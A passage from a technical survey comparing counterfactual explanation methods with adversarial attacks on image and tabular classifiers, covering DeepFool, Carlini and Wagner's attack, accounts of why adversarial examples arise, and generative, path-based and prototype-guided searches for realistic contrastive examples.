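For a linear score with weights **w**, the penalised step given earlier is **w** multiplied by *m*/(‖**w**‖² + λ), where λ multiplies the squared distance and *m* is now the increase in score needed to reach the boundary. DeepFool's step to the boundary, before it adds a small overshoot, is **w** multiplied by *m*/‖**w**‖². The penalised step therefore has the same direction but is shorter by a fraction λ/(‖**w**‖² + λ). With the weights 3 and 4 from the earlier example, it is about 4 per cent shorter when λ is 1 and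 0.04 per cent shorter when λ is 0.01.

The two steps are therefore equal only in the limit as λ approaches zero. When λ is exactly zero, distance does not affect the search, so any boundary point is equally good.

Pawelczyk and colleagues instead incorrectly state that the steps are equal when λ is ‖**w**‖²/(‖**w**‖² − 1). For the weights 3 and 4, this λ is about 1.04, and the penalised search still stops at a score of −0.12. The mistake comes from the paper's appendix, which omits a factor of 1/λ when simplifying the formula for the step. The paper's general bounds include this factor, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

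Carlini and Wagner's attack can match DeepFool's step exactly. To make a negative score positive, it minimises the squared distance plus *a* × max(0, −2*s*(*x′*)), where *s*(*x′*) is the score and *a* sets the weight on changing the label. The second term is zero at the boundary and beyond it, so moving further would only increase the distance. For a linear score, the attack reaches the closest boundary point once *a* is at least *m*/‖**w**‖², which is 0.12 in the worked case.

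Pawelczyk and colleagues also give upper bounds on the distance between the methods' outputs, but these can be very loose. In the worked case with λ = 1, the outputs of the penalised search and DeepFool are 0.02 units apart, while the bound is 14.4. As λ approaches zero, so does the actual distance, but the bound grows without limit. The researchers found no violations of their bounds on real data, but because the bounds can be so loose, this is weak evidence that the outputs were similar.

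C-CHVAE and NAE both convert an input to a short code, then look for a nearby code that produces an input with a different label. If they use the same generative model and can change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their outputs then differ by at most *L*(*r*₁ + *r*₂), even if the searches go in opposite directions. Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are how far each search moves the code, and *L* is the most that the resulting input can change per unit of movement.

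Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which has a linear score, and a small neural network on each of three tabular datasets: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (10,000 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). They looked for changes that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. They counted two methods' outputs as matching if the distance between them, adjusted for the number of features, was below a small threshold. On this measure, the penalised search was similar to DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the two generative methods were more similar to each other than to the rest.

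They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and measured whether two methods gave the same order. The table gives the average rank correlations for the neural networks on two datasets. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

| Attack | Penalised search, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Penalised search, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
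| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The results depended more on whether a method used gradients or a generative model than on whether it was designed for explanation or attack. The correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 are unsurprising, because C-CHVAE and NAE shared the same generative model in these experiments. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of a change, so it would still be 1 if one method moved inputs ten times as far as another in the same direction.

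These comparisons show that the methods are often interchangeable on tabular data, but not whether a given output is an adversarial example, because Pawelczyk and colleagues did not check the outputs' correct labels. They ask whether lenders trick their own models by issuing counterfactual explanations. The answer can differ between explanations, even with the same search method. In the loan example, advice to earn €1,000 more leads to a correct approval, while advice to get two more pets leads to a mistaken one.

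The same kind of search can also give very different results on different classifiers. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that standard gradient searches on images tend to produce adversarial examples with imperceptible changes. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that produced visible changes on networks robust to imperceptible ones. The paper interprets these visible changes as counterfactual explanations. Without a target label, one attack changed the predicted label to the one closest in meaning to the original. With "snail" as the target, it changed the image differently for each of two networks. Visible changes are easier for people to judge, but someone still has to check whether the altered image shows a snail.

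## Why the nearest boundary crossing often lies outside the data distribution

Training adjusts a classifier to label the training data correctly, but has much less influence on how it labels inputs unlike the training data. Photographs have thousands of features but vary in far fewer ways, so most directions in input space contain almost no data. A search that only minimises distance treats all directions alike, and the model's boundary may be much closer in an empty direction than in any direction in which real inputs vary.

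### A boundary that the data do not fix

Suppose every input has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but *x*₂ is always 0. One class is at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A classifier with the score *x*₁ + 10*x*₂ changes its label where the score is 0. It classifies every input correctly, because the two classes have scores of −1 and 1.

Along the axis, the boundary is 1 unit from (1, 0). But the score changes ten times as fast with *x*₂ as with *x*₁, so the shortest route to the boundary is almost vertical. It ends at (0.990, −0.099), about 0.1 units away. A search for the closest contrastive example would return a point just beyond this one. No real input has a negative *x*₂, so the returned point is out-of-distribution. It is also an adversarial example if the correct label depends only on *x*₁.

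Any other weight on *x*₂ would fit the data equally well. With a weight of 0, the closest boundary point is 1 unit away and on the axis. With a weight of 100, it is 0.01 units away. Accuracy on real inputs is 100 per cent in every case, so it can't be used to tell these classifiers apart.

Real data have a similar shape in many more dimensions. *GradID* (2025) distinguishes the number of features from the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters that can describe the data without losing much information. Every point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates, but the sheet is a two-dimensional surface. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, is made up of 3,072 numbers. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions account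 for 90 per cent of the variation in these photographs. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, 86 directions account for the same share. The data vary only slightly in each of the other directions.

The off-axis example shows that the closest boundary point can be outside the data distribution, but not that this happens in trained networks. Researchers have proposed four main accounts of adversarial examples, which imply different things about where these examples lie.

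### Low-probability pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their penalised search, much like that of Wachter and colleagues, found a very close adversarial example for every image they tried. They suggested that these examples occupy "pockets" that have extremely low probability but lie close to almost every real image, much as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that correctly sorts numbers into positive and negative, except for fractions, which it always gets wrong. The classifier would almost certainly pass a test on randomly chosen numbers, because a random number is almost certain not to be a fraction.

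If adversarial examples lie in small pockets, random changes to an image should seldom produce one. For two small MNIST networks, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel caused every training image to be misclassified, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

But a flat boundary would produce the same result. In 784 dimensions, a random step typically moves only 1/28 of its length towards a flat boundary, so it can easily fail to reach a boundary that a well-chosen step of the same length would cross. Tanay and Griffin also object that the pockets account does not explain why training would create pockets. Examples made for the larger of the two networks also fooled the smaller one 20 per cent of the time, so they are not simply accidents of one training run.

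### Many small changes to a linear score

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a linear score is enough to produce adversarial examples. If every feature changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of features. With *m* = 1 and ε = 0.01, a change too small to notice in any single feature, the score rises by 7.84 for an MNIST digit with 784 features and by about 1,505 for a photograph with 150,528.

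On this account, adversarial examples fill a broad region on the far side of a nearly flat boundary. They should also get closer to real inputs as the number of features grows, regardless of where the data lie.

Tanay and Griffin object that the classifier's score for the original image can also grow with the number of features, so the change in score stays the same relative to it. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in images of 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels. At both sizes, it took a change of about 0.16 per pixel to make the classifiers misclassify 99 per cent of test digits.

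They also constructed two classes of images without adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image to its boundary turned the right half grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes.

The effect of extra features depends on how well the weights line up with the input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small change to the input is enough to cross the boundary when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. If the weights point in a random direction relative to the input, the distance to a boundary through the origin is typically the input's length divided by the square root of *n*, the number of features. That is 3.6 per cent of the input's length for 784 features and 0.26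 per cent for 150,528. Enlarging the digits did not reduce the relative distance in this way, because the weights still matched the visible difference between a 3 and a 7.

For neural networks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that higher resolution makes adversarial examples easier to find. It compared sets of images designed to isolate the effect of resolution. As resolution rose, the smallest change needed for a fixed success rate fell steadily, even for networks designed to be robust. This doesn't establish that linearity is the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the linear account assumes.

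### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's account generalises the off-axis example. They argue that a boundary can separate the classes in the data well but still pass very close to the data in directions where inputs hardly vary. Adversarial examples would then lie just outside the data distribution in those directions.

They calculate that such a tilt can have little effect on accuracy. If the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of inputs. If the data do not vary at all in the second direction, the tilt changes no labels.

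Overfitting can cause this kind of tilt. In one test, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 per cent of their half-noise images with pure noise, which gave a classifier no real rule to learn. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the boundary tilted 3 degrees from the one halfway between the average images of the two classes. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted all the training images, including the meaningless ones, and its boundary tilted 87 degrees, so that barely visible changes to an image could reverse its label.

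A more extreme case came from rescaling MNIST digits so that every direction had the same variance. Rounding errors had left tiny variations in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5 per cent of test digits, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the label it assigned.

When Tanay and Griffin used the original pixel values, however, the boundary never tilted along completely flat directions, because a tilt there can't help fit the training data and their training method keeps weights as small as it can. Neural networks start training with random weights, and Melamed and colleagues prove that some of these can remain after training. In the off-axis example, each training step changes the weight on *x*₂ by an amount proportional to *x*₂, which is 0 for every training input, so a weight that starts at 10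 is still 10 at the end of training.

Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Training changes only the weights leading into the hidden layer. Let *d* be the number of features, ℓ the number of empty directions, and *k* the number of the *m* hidden units that are active for a given input. The slope of the score in the empty directions is then very likely to be at least

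√(*k*ℓ / 2*md*)

If half the units are active and 90 per cent of the directions are empty, this is 0.47 per unit of distance. The length of an image grows as the square root of *d*, while the scores of inputs near the boundary grow much more slowly, so a change that is small relative to the image can cross the boundary.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a short step into the empty directions changes the label, and that the same step works for many inputs. This second result requires far more empty directions than hidden units. For images with 3,072 numbers, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. The proof therefore shows that training can leave the boundary close to the data in empty directions, but not that this is the main cause of adversarial examples in large networks. Penalizing large weights, or starting with smaller initial weights, moves the boundary further away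 in those directions.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

A small change to the off-axis example gives a different explanation. Suppose *x*₂ is 0.1 for the class at *x*₁ = 1 and −0.1 for the class at *x*₁ = −1. It now predicts the label perfectly, although its values differ by only 0.2. The closest boundary point to (1, 0.1) is about (0.98, −0.10), only 0.2 units away. At that point, *x*₁ has hardly changed, but *x*₂ is almost at its value for the other class.

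Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real images contain many useful but non-robust features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so networks learn any useful feature, whether or not people notice it.

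Their key experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the new class. They gave each training image a target label and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it that label. They then stored the altered image with the target label, so a picture that people would still recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

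In one version of the experiment, the target was random, so an image's visible content had almost no relation to its label. In the other, every image of a class received the label of the next class on the list, so a network that learned the visible content would get almost every test image wrong. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of animal photographs sorted into nine broad groups.

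| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would classify 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the version with random targets, some visible evidence of the target might have remained, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work showing that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. In the other version, the visible content suggested the wrong class, so the 43.7 per cent accuracy is stronger evidence that the changes themselves contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

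Another experiment removed such patterns from the training data. For each training image, the researchers took an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network represented the two in almost the same way. A CIFAR-10 network trained in the usual way on the adjusted images resisted small attacks 48 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained in the same way on the originals. Its accuracy on unattacked images was lower, at 85 per cent compared with 95 per cent.

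These results are difficult to explain if adversarial changes only exploit directions in which real data does not vary. In the original off-axis example, *x*₂ is always 0 in real data, so learning to use it would not help a classifier label that data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and cite a set of them that Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network could not learn to classify real images.

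An adversarial example that uses a predictive pattern can still be out-of-distribution. In the modified example, no real input combines an *x*₁ of 0.98 with a negative *x*₂, though each value is close to one in the data. A contrastive example of this kind shows something the classifier uses to separate the classes, but people may be unable to recognise it.

### Adversarial examples within the data distribution

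Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples are from real data. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, stretching, slanting and rotating them. Because they knew exactly how the images were made, they could find, for any adversarial example, the closest possible image of the same letter and font. This was almost always the image the attack had started from, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the data. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the shape of the data from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

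The right angle is weaker evidence for a tilted boundary than it may seem, because a random change to 784 pixels would also be almost perpendicular to the six directions in which an image could vary once its letter and font were fixed. The result does show that the adversarial examples lay outside the set of images the process could produce for that letter and font.

Stutz and colleagues then restricted the search to changes that the process could produce, such as a different rotation. They still found adversarial examples, but with much more difficulty. For handwritten characters and clothing, they used generative models trained separately on each class, which helped preserve the correct label. Some of the resulting changes removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, while those from ordinary attacks looked like random noise. The generative models were imperfect, so some of their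 images may have been slightly outside the true distribution.

As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of the restricted search for adversarial examples fell along with the classifier's error rate on ordinary test images. The success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly changed unless training included adversarial examples. Adding real images apparently corrected the boundary among real images without moving it further from them in other directions.

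A classifier with a very low error rate can still make mistakes close to most real inputs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for any classifier on a simple set of high-dimensional data. For example, on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, two random points are typically 1.41 units apart. If a classifier gets 0.1 per cent of the surface wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.11. These errors are within the data distribution, so an adversarial example's closeness to a real input does not by itself show that the example lies outside the distribution.

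### Distance to the boundary in chosen directions

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in chosen directions, using a version of DeepFool restricted to those directions. They first trained a network on artificial data with 100 features, where one direction separated the two classes perfectly and the other 99 contained only random noise.

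| Directions available to the search | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
| Three noise directions | 102.0 |

The closest boundary crossing was therefore in the direction that distinguishes the classes, unlike in the off-axis example. Here, inputs of both classes varied widely in the noise directions, so the training data contained plenty of evidence that those directions did not affect the label, whereas the off-axis data contained no evidence about *x*₂ because it never varied.

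Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the off-axis example. They removed all the fine detail (high spatial frequencies) from CIFAR-10 images, so the training data didn't vary in those directions. The trained network became almost insensitive to fine detail. If random starting weights always survived in directions without variation, the boundary might have remained close there. A network already trained on the original images also became insensitive after a little further training on the filtered ones.

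These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The filters respond to both coarse and fine patterns, so training on coarse patterns may also change the response to fine ones. The networks studied by Melamed and colleagues have a separate weight for every pixel, so training can leave their response to some directions unchanged. This difference may explain why the results differ, but neither study tested it.

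Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested whether the data or the type of network determined the directions in which the boundary was close. In networks trained on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the boundary was close in the directions of coarse patterns and distant in the directions of fine detail. When the researchers swapped coarse and fine patterns in the training images, the distances largely swapped too. They conclude that networks create boundaries only where the data contain features that distinguish the classes. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account and suggests that many nearby crossings depend on real differences between classes, even when the resulting image is unrealistic.

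### The gap between data and input dimensions

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli compared the dimension of real images with that of all the images a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample the second set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was over 90 per cent confident. They measured effective dimension by how variation is spread across directions. It is 20 if the variation is spread evenly over 20 directions, and lower if a few of those directions dominate.

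| Images in one class | Numbers per image | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Confidently labelled by an ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Confidently labelled by the most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 |

On ImageNet, the set of confidently labelled images had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while the set of real photographs of a class had about 20. CLIP, a network that matches images to text, gave similarly high figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters. Most of the generated images looked like noise.

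A region that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any input. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which each class region is an ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance between two random images in this space is 512. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072.

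They also tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust. The search also had to move random images further to reach those regions. However, the random images already varied in every direction, so if only a small change makes the network classify noise as a cat, the search's results will still vary in nearly every direction. High dimension and short distance are therefore partly the same observation, and their correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

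The comparison with people is also imperfect because the figure of 10 describes the photographs in the data set, not all the images that people can recognise. A photograph of a cat with faint noise added to every pixel still looks like a cat, so the images that people recognise also extend slightly in all 3,072 directions.

For the most robust networks, a few searches that started from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. This happened only for classes with unusually low-dimensional regions. In one network, the regions for those three classes had effective dimensions of 140, 133 and 80, still well above those of real photographs.

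## Searching for contrastive examples within the data distribution

An ordinary search for a contrastive example can move in any direction, including the many directions in which real inputs hardly vary. The most common way to keep the search near the data is to restrict it to the outputs of a generative model. Other methods move between real examples or pull the search towards typical members of the new class. All these methods produce more realistic contrastive examples, but they can hide some of what the classifier responds to and don't rule out adversarial examples.

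### Changing a code instead of an input

A generative model *G* turns a short list of numbers, called a code *z*, into an output *G*(*z*) that resembles its training data. A variational autoencoder also has an encoder, which gives the code for an existing input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) usually has no encoder, so a program has to search for a code whose output matches the input.

In the earlier off-axis example, the two classes lay at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the classifier's score was *x*₁ + 10*x*₂. The closest boundary point to (1, 0) was about 0.1 units away and off the axis. Now suppose that a generative model produces only points with *x*₂ = 0, so *G*(*z*) = (*z*, 0). A search over codes *z* can only move along the axis, and it reaches the boundary at (0, 0), 1 unit away.

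The restricted search would reach the same point if the weight on *x*₂ were 0 or 100, so it shows how the classifier separates points on the axis but not how sensitive the classifier is to *x*₂. Someone testing the classifier's resistance to attack would also need the unrestricted search.

The point (0, 0) is also not a real input, because the data contain nothing between the two classes. When two classes are well separated, no boundary point between them lies within the data distribution. A generative model's output usually changes smoothly with its code, so the model can fill such gaps with inputs that never occur.

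### Activation maximisation, xGEMs and CDeepEx

Three methods search codes in this way but aim at different places relative to the boundary.

Activation maximisation looks for an input that produces the highest possible activation in a chosen unit of a network, such as the output for "candle". Without some restriction, it tends to produce unrecognisable images that excite the unit anyway. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, therefore searched the codes of an image generator for the one that maximises

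*a*(*G*(*z*)) − λ‖*z*‖

Here *a* is the unit's activation, ‖*z*‖ is the length of the code, and λ is a small penalty, which they set to 0.005. They also kept each number in the code within a range based on real images. The resulting images looked almost real and sometimes revealed what the network had learned. For example, if an image made to excite the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the unit probably responds to grass too.

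Under this objective, a higher activation is always better and no term depends on an original input or the boundary, so the search continues far into the target class.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, start from the code of a given input *x* and minimise

*d*(*x*, *G*(*z*)) + λ*ℓ*(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*)

Here *d* measures the distance from the original, and *ℓ* is the classifier's training loss for the target label *y*, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that label. This is Wachter and colleagues' trade-off, with the search confined to the generator's outputs. Joshi and colleagues define the result as the minimum of this sum, but describe the search as stopping where the label switches, which can be a different point.

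*CDeepEx*, by Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, searches for a point on the decision boundary. It minimises ‖*z* − *z*₀‖², where *z*₀ is the original input's code, subject to two conditions: the original and target labels must be equally likely, and both must be more likely than every other label by a set margin. These are essentially the conditions for a flip point.

To see the difference in the off-axis example, suppose each search starts at *z* = 1 and aims for the class at −1, and codes must lie between −3 and 3.

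| Method | Final code | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | −3 | far beyond the examples of the new class |
| xGEMs, full minimum with λ = 10 | −0.68 | past the boundary |
| xGEMs, stopping when the label switches | just below 0 | just past the boundary |
| CDeepEx | 0 | on the boundary |

The xGEMs figures use squared distance and the usual loss for a two-label classifier. With λ below 4, the minimum would fall short of the boundary.

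CDeepEx's second condition matters when there are more than two labels. Feghahati and colleagues compared their method with their own version of xGEMs, which lacked this condition. On handwritten digits, that version typically made the two chosen labels equally likely but a third likelier than either, so the explanation showed traces of an unrelated digit. Joshi and colleagues had described xGEMs for classifiers with two labels, where this can't happen.

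Both groups used their methods to look for bias in classifiers of hair colour. Joshi and colleagues trained one classifier on a mixed set of faces and another on a set where all the black-haired people were male and all the blond people were female. They then generated a contrastive example for each face and used a separate network to check whether its apparent gender had changed. It had changed for 17 per cent of faces with the first classifier and 43 per cent with the second. For blond women, the share rose from 5 to 50 per cent.

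This is good evidence that the second classifier relied more on gender, because both searches used the same kind of generator. The figures for a single classifier are harder to interpret. Even with the first classifier, 46 per cent of the examples made from black-haired men changed gender. If the generator's training data contained few blond men, it may have been easiest to turn black hair blond by also making the face female, whatever features the classifier used.

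Feghahati and colleagues found that a different classifier seemed to use eye colour to judge hair colour. To check, they lightened the eyes in a photograph of a dark-haired woman, and the probability of "blonde female" rose. But it stayed below 10 per cent in the case they plotted, so lightening the eyes was not enough to change the classification.

### Random codes for tabular data

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, introduced C-CHVAE, which needs only the classifier's labels. It encodes a person's record, draws random codes from a thin shell around that code, decodes them and checks how the classifier labels the decoded records. If no label has changed, it tries the next shell outward. Otherwise, it returns the example whose code is closest to the original's. The search stops if it reaches codes outside the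 range of the training data.

Features such as age stay fixed, and the decoder uses them when filling in the rest. The method measures distance between codes, so it does not need a definition of how far apart two occupations are.

In one test, the data formed three clusters and the classifier approved points where *x*₂ was above 6. Two earlier methods changed only *x*₂, which moved points from the lower-right cluster to an empty area at the upper right. Most of C-CHVAE's examples landed in areas that contained data.

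On two sets of credit data, C-CHVAE's examples were less often outliers and were better connected to correctly classified people. However, they generally required larger changes, measured in percentiles. Raising an income from the 40th to the 95th percentile, for example, counts as a change of 55, regardless of the dollar amount. Realism can therefore make advice harder to follow. It also doesn't guarantee that examples are informative about the boundary, since copies built from C-CHVAE's examples had low fidelity.

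### Paths through real examples

A contrastive example can be realistic but hard to reach from the starting point. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) compare four possible contrastive examples for one input. Two lie in areas with little data. The third lies in a dense area, but a sparse area separates it from the input. They prefer the fourth, which is further away than the third but connected to the input by a path through dense data.

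FACE builds a graph whose nodes are the training examples and links pairs that are close together. In its basic form, the weight of a link is its length multiplied by −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated density of data at the midpoint, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight to an example that the classifier gives the new label with enough confidence.

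For example, a direct link 1 unit long through an area with a density of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Three links, each 0.6 units long, through areas with a density of 0.5 have a total weight of 1.2, so FACE uses the longer route. Users can also delete links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

On handwritten digits, FACE found a path from a 0 through several other 0s to an 8. Every point on the path is a training image, so none can be an artefact of a generative model. However, the path locates the decision boundary imprecisely, because it shows only that the label changes somewhere between two real images. On artificial data, FACE found no result when the limit on link length was strict, and when the limit was loose, its paths could cross areas with no data and lead to poor results.

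*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) extends the idea by summing the negative log-likelihood along every small segment of a path, so the total doesn't depend only on midpoints.

### Class prototypes

An altered input can resemble the data as a whole without resembling the class the model now assigns it. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values at under £500,000. Adding only bedrooms might raise the valuation above that figure, but the house would have far less floor space than most houses in the higher price range.

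Their method changes the input directly, guided by an encoder. For each class, they take the examples the classifier assigns to it, find the few whose encodings are closest to the original's, and average those encodings to get a prototype. They then choose the nearest prototype from another class and include the squared distance to it in the loss that the search minimises.

An experiment on handwritten digits compared several versions of the method. Realism was measured with two autoencoders, one trained on the new class and one on the original class. The new-class autoencoder's error in reproducing the contrastive example was divided by the original-class autoencoder's error. A ratio below 1 means that the example looks more like the new class than the original.

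| Terms in the search | Average time | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score and size of change | 13.1 seconds | 1.56 |
| The same, plus a general autoencoder | 8.4 seconds | 1.36 |
| Score, size of change and prototype | 3.1 seconds | 1.16 |
| Size of change and prototype only | 1.9 seconds | 1.10 |

Prototypes made the search faster and its results more realistic, but the autoencoder for the original digit still tended to reproduce the results better than the autoencoder for the new digit. The ratio of the second autoencoder's error to the first's averaged above 1 even in the best case. On breast tumour data, prototypes lowered this ratio from 2.07 to 0.94.

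The last version in the table uses the classifier only to label the examples used to build the prototypes and to check when the label has changed. It chooses a direction without the classifier's score, which avoids 1,568 queries per step for a digit when the classifier's gradients are unavailable. But the resulting example shows where a path towards a typical member of the new class crosses the boundary, and many of the changes along that path may have had no effect on the classifier.

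### Gradients that follow the data

A search can also produce recognisable changes without a generative model if the classifier is robust. Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by training it on attacked versions of its inputs.

In the off-axis example, adversarial training would push the weight on *x*₂ towards 0, because a large weight lets an attacker reverse the label with a small change to *x*₂. The gradient of the score would go from (1, 10) to nearly (1, 0), so it would point almost along the axis, the direction in which real inputs differ.

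Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove more generally that if a model is more robust to changes that leave the data than to changes that stay within them, its gradients lie approximately along the data. They confirm the pattern in networks made robust by three methods, including adversarial training, and find that networks with more of this robustness have gradients more like those of generative models. More robustness isn't always better. They distinguish weaker and excessive levels from a range that suits the data, and the level affects both accuracy and how recognisable the gradients are.

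Diffusion-based methods combine such gradients with a generative model. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To create a contrastive example, a program can add some noise to the original photograph and then remove it, shifting the image at each step in the direction that raises the target label's probability. With an ordinary classifier, that direction may consist mostly of patterns people can't see. Some methods therefore use a robust classifier's gradient, or keep only the part of the ordinary classifier's gradient that points in roughly the same direction as the robust one's.

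This makes the images clearer but can misrepresent the classifier being explained. Suppose that classifier predicts hair colour from the eyes, while the robust classifier guiding the search uses the hair. The search would lighten the hair, and might also lighten the eyes because the two often go together in photographs. If it did, the explained classifier's label would change because of the eyes, but a viewer would attribute the change to the hair. The image would still be a contrastive example, but the visible difference would mostly reflect the robust classifier. Reversing one change at a time and rerunning the explained classifier would help expose the mistake.

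A generator can add its own bias. Nguyen and colleagues got their clearest images from the network whose internal representations they used to train the generator. Images for two networks with different designs were worse, so a poor image may reflect a mismatch between the generator and the classifier rather than a fault in the classifier.

### Robust perceptual geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network to measure distance, while the classifier being explained still assigns the label. They argue that earlier searches over codes produced adversarial examples partly because they measured distance in pixels or with an ordinary network's features.

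Their measure compares two images by how differently they activate several layers of a robust network. It averages the squared differences in activation within each layer, so that large layers don't dominate. Visible changes usually alter these activations more than faint noise does.

The method, called Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), optimises a whole path of codes from the original image to the new one. It minimises the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring images on the path. Squaring discourages sudden jumps because uneven steps give a larger sum. For example, covering 1 unit in two equal steps gives a sum of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while steps of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82.

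In the first phase, the path runs from the original to an arbitrary real example of the target class. Both ends stay fixed while the program adjusts the codes between them. In the second phase, the far end can move, and the program adds the explained classifier's loss for the target label, giving it more weight over time. At intervals, the program looks for the image closest to the original among those on the path that already have the target label. That image becomes the new end of the path, and the program inserts new codes to refill it. This gradually moves the result back towards the original.

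Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves, and compared it with four other searches over codes. Much like xGEMs, REVISE balances pixel distance against the classifier's loss, while VSGD uses only the loss. RSGD adjusts its steps for the generator's distortion of pixel distances, and RSGD-C adjusts them for distortion of distances in the explained classifier's features. The table gives the results for animal faces.

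| Method | Pixel distance | Robust distance | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 2.90 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

Pixel distance here is Euclidean. Robust FID uses a robust network's features to measure how much the results, as a group, differ from real images of the target class, and lower is better. The semantic margin is positive when a result lies among real examples of the target class in a robust network's feature space.

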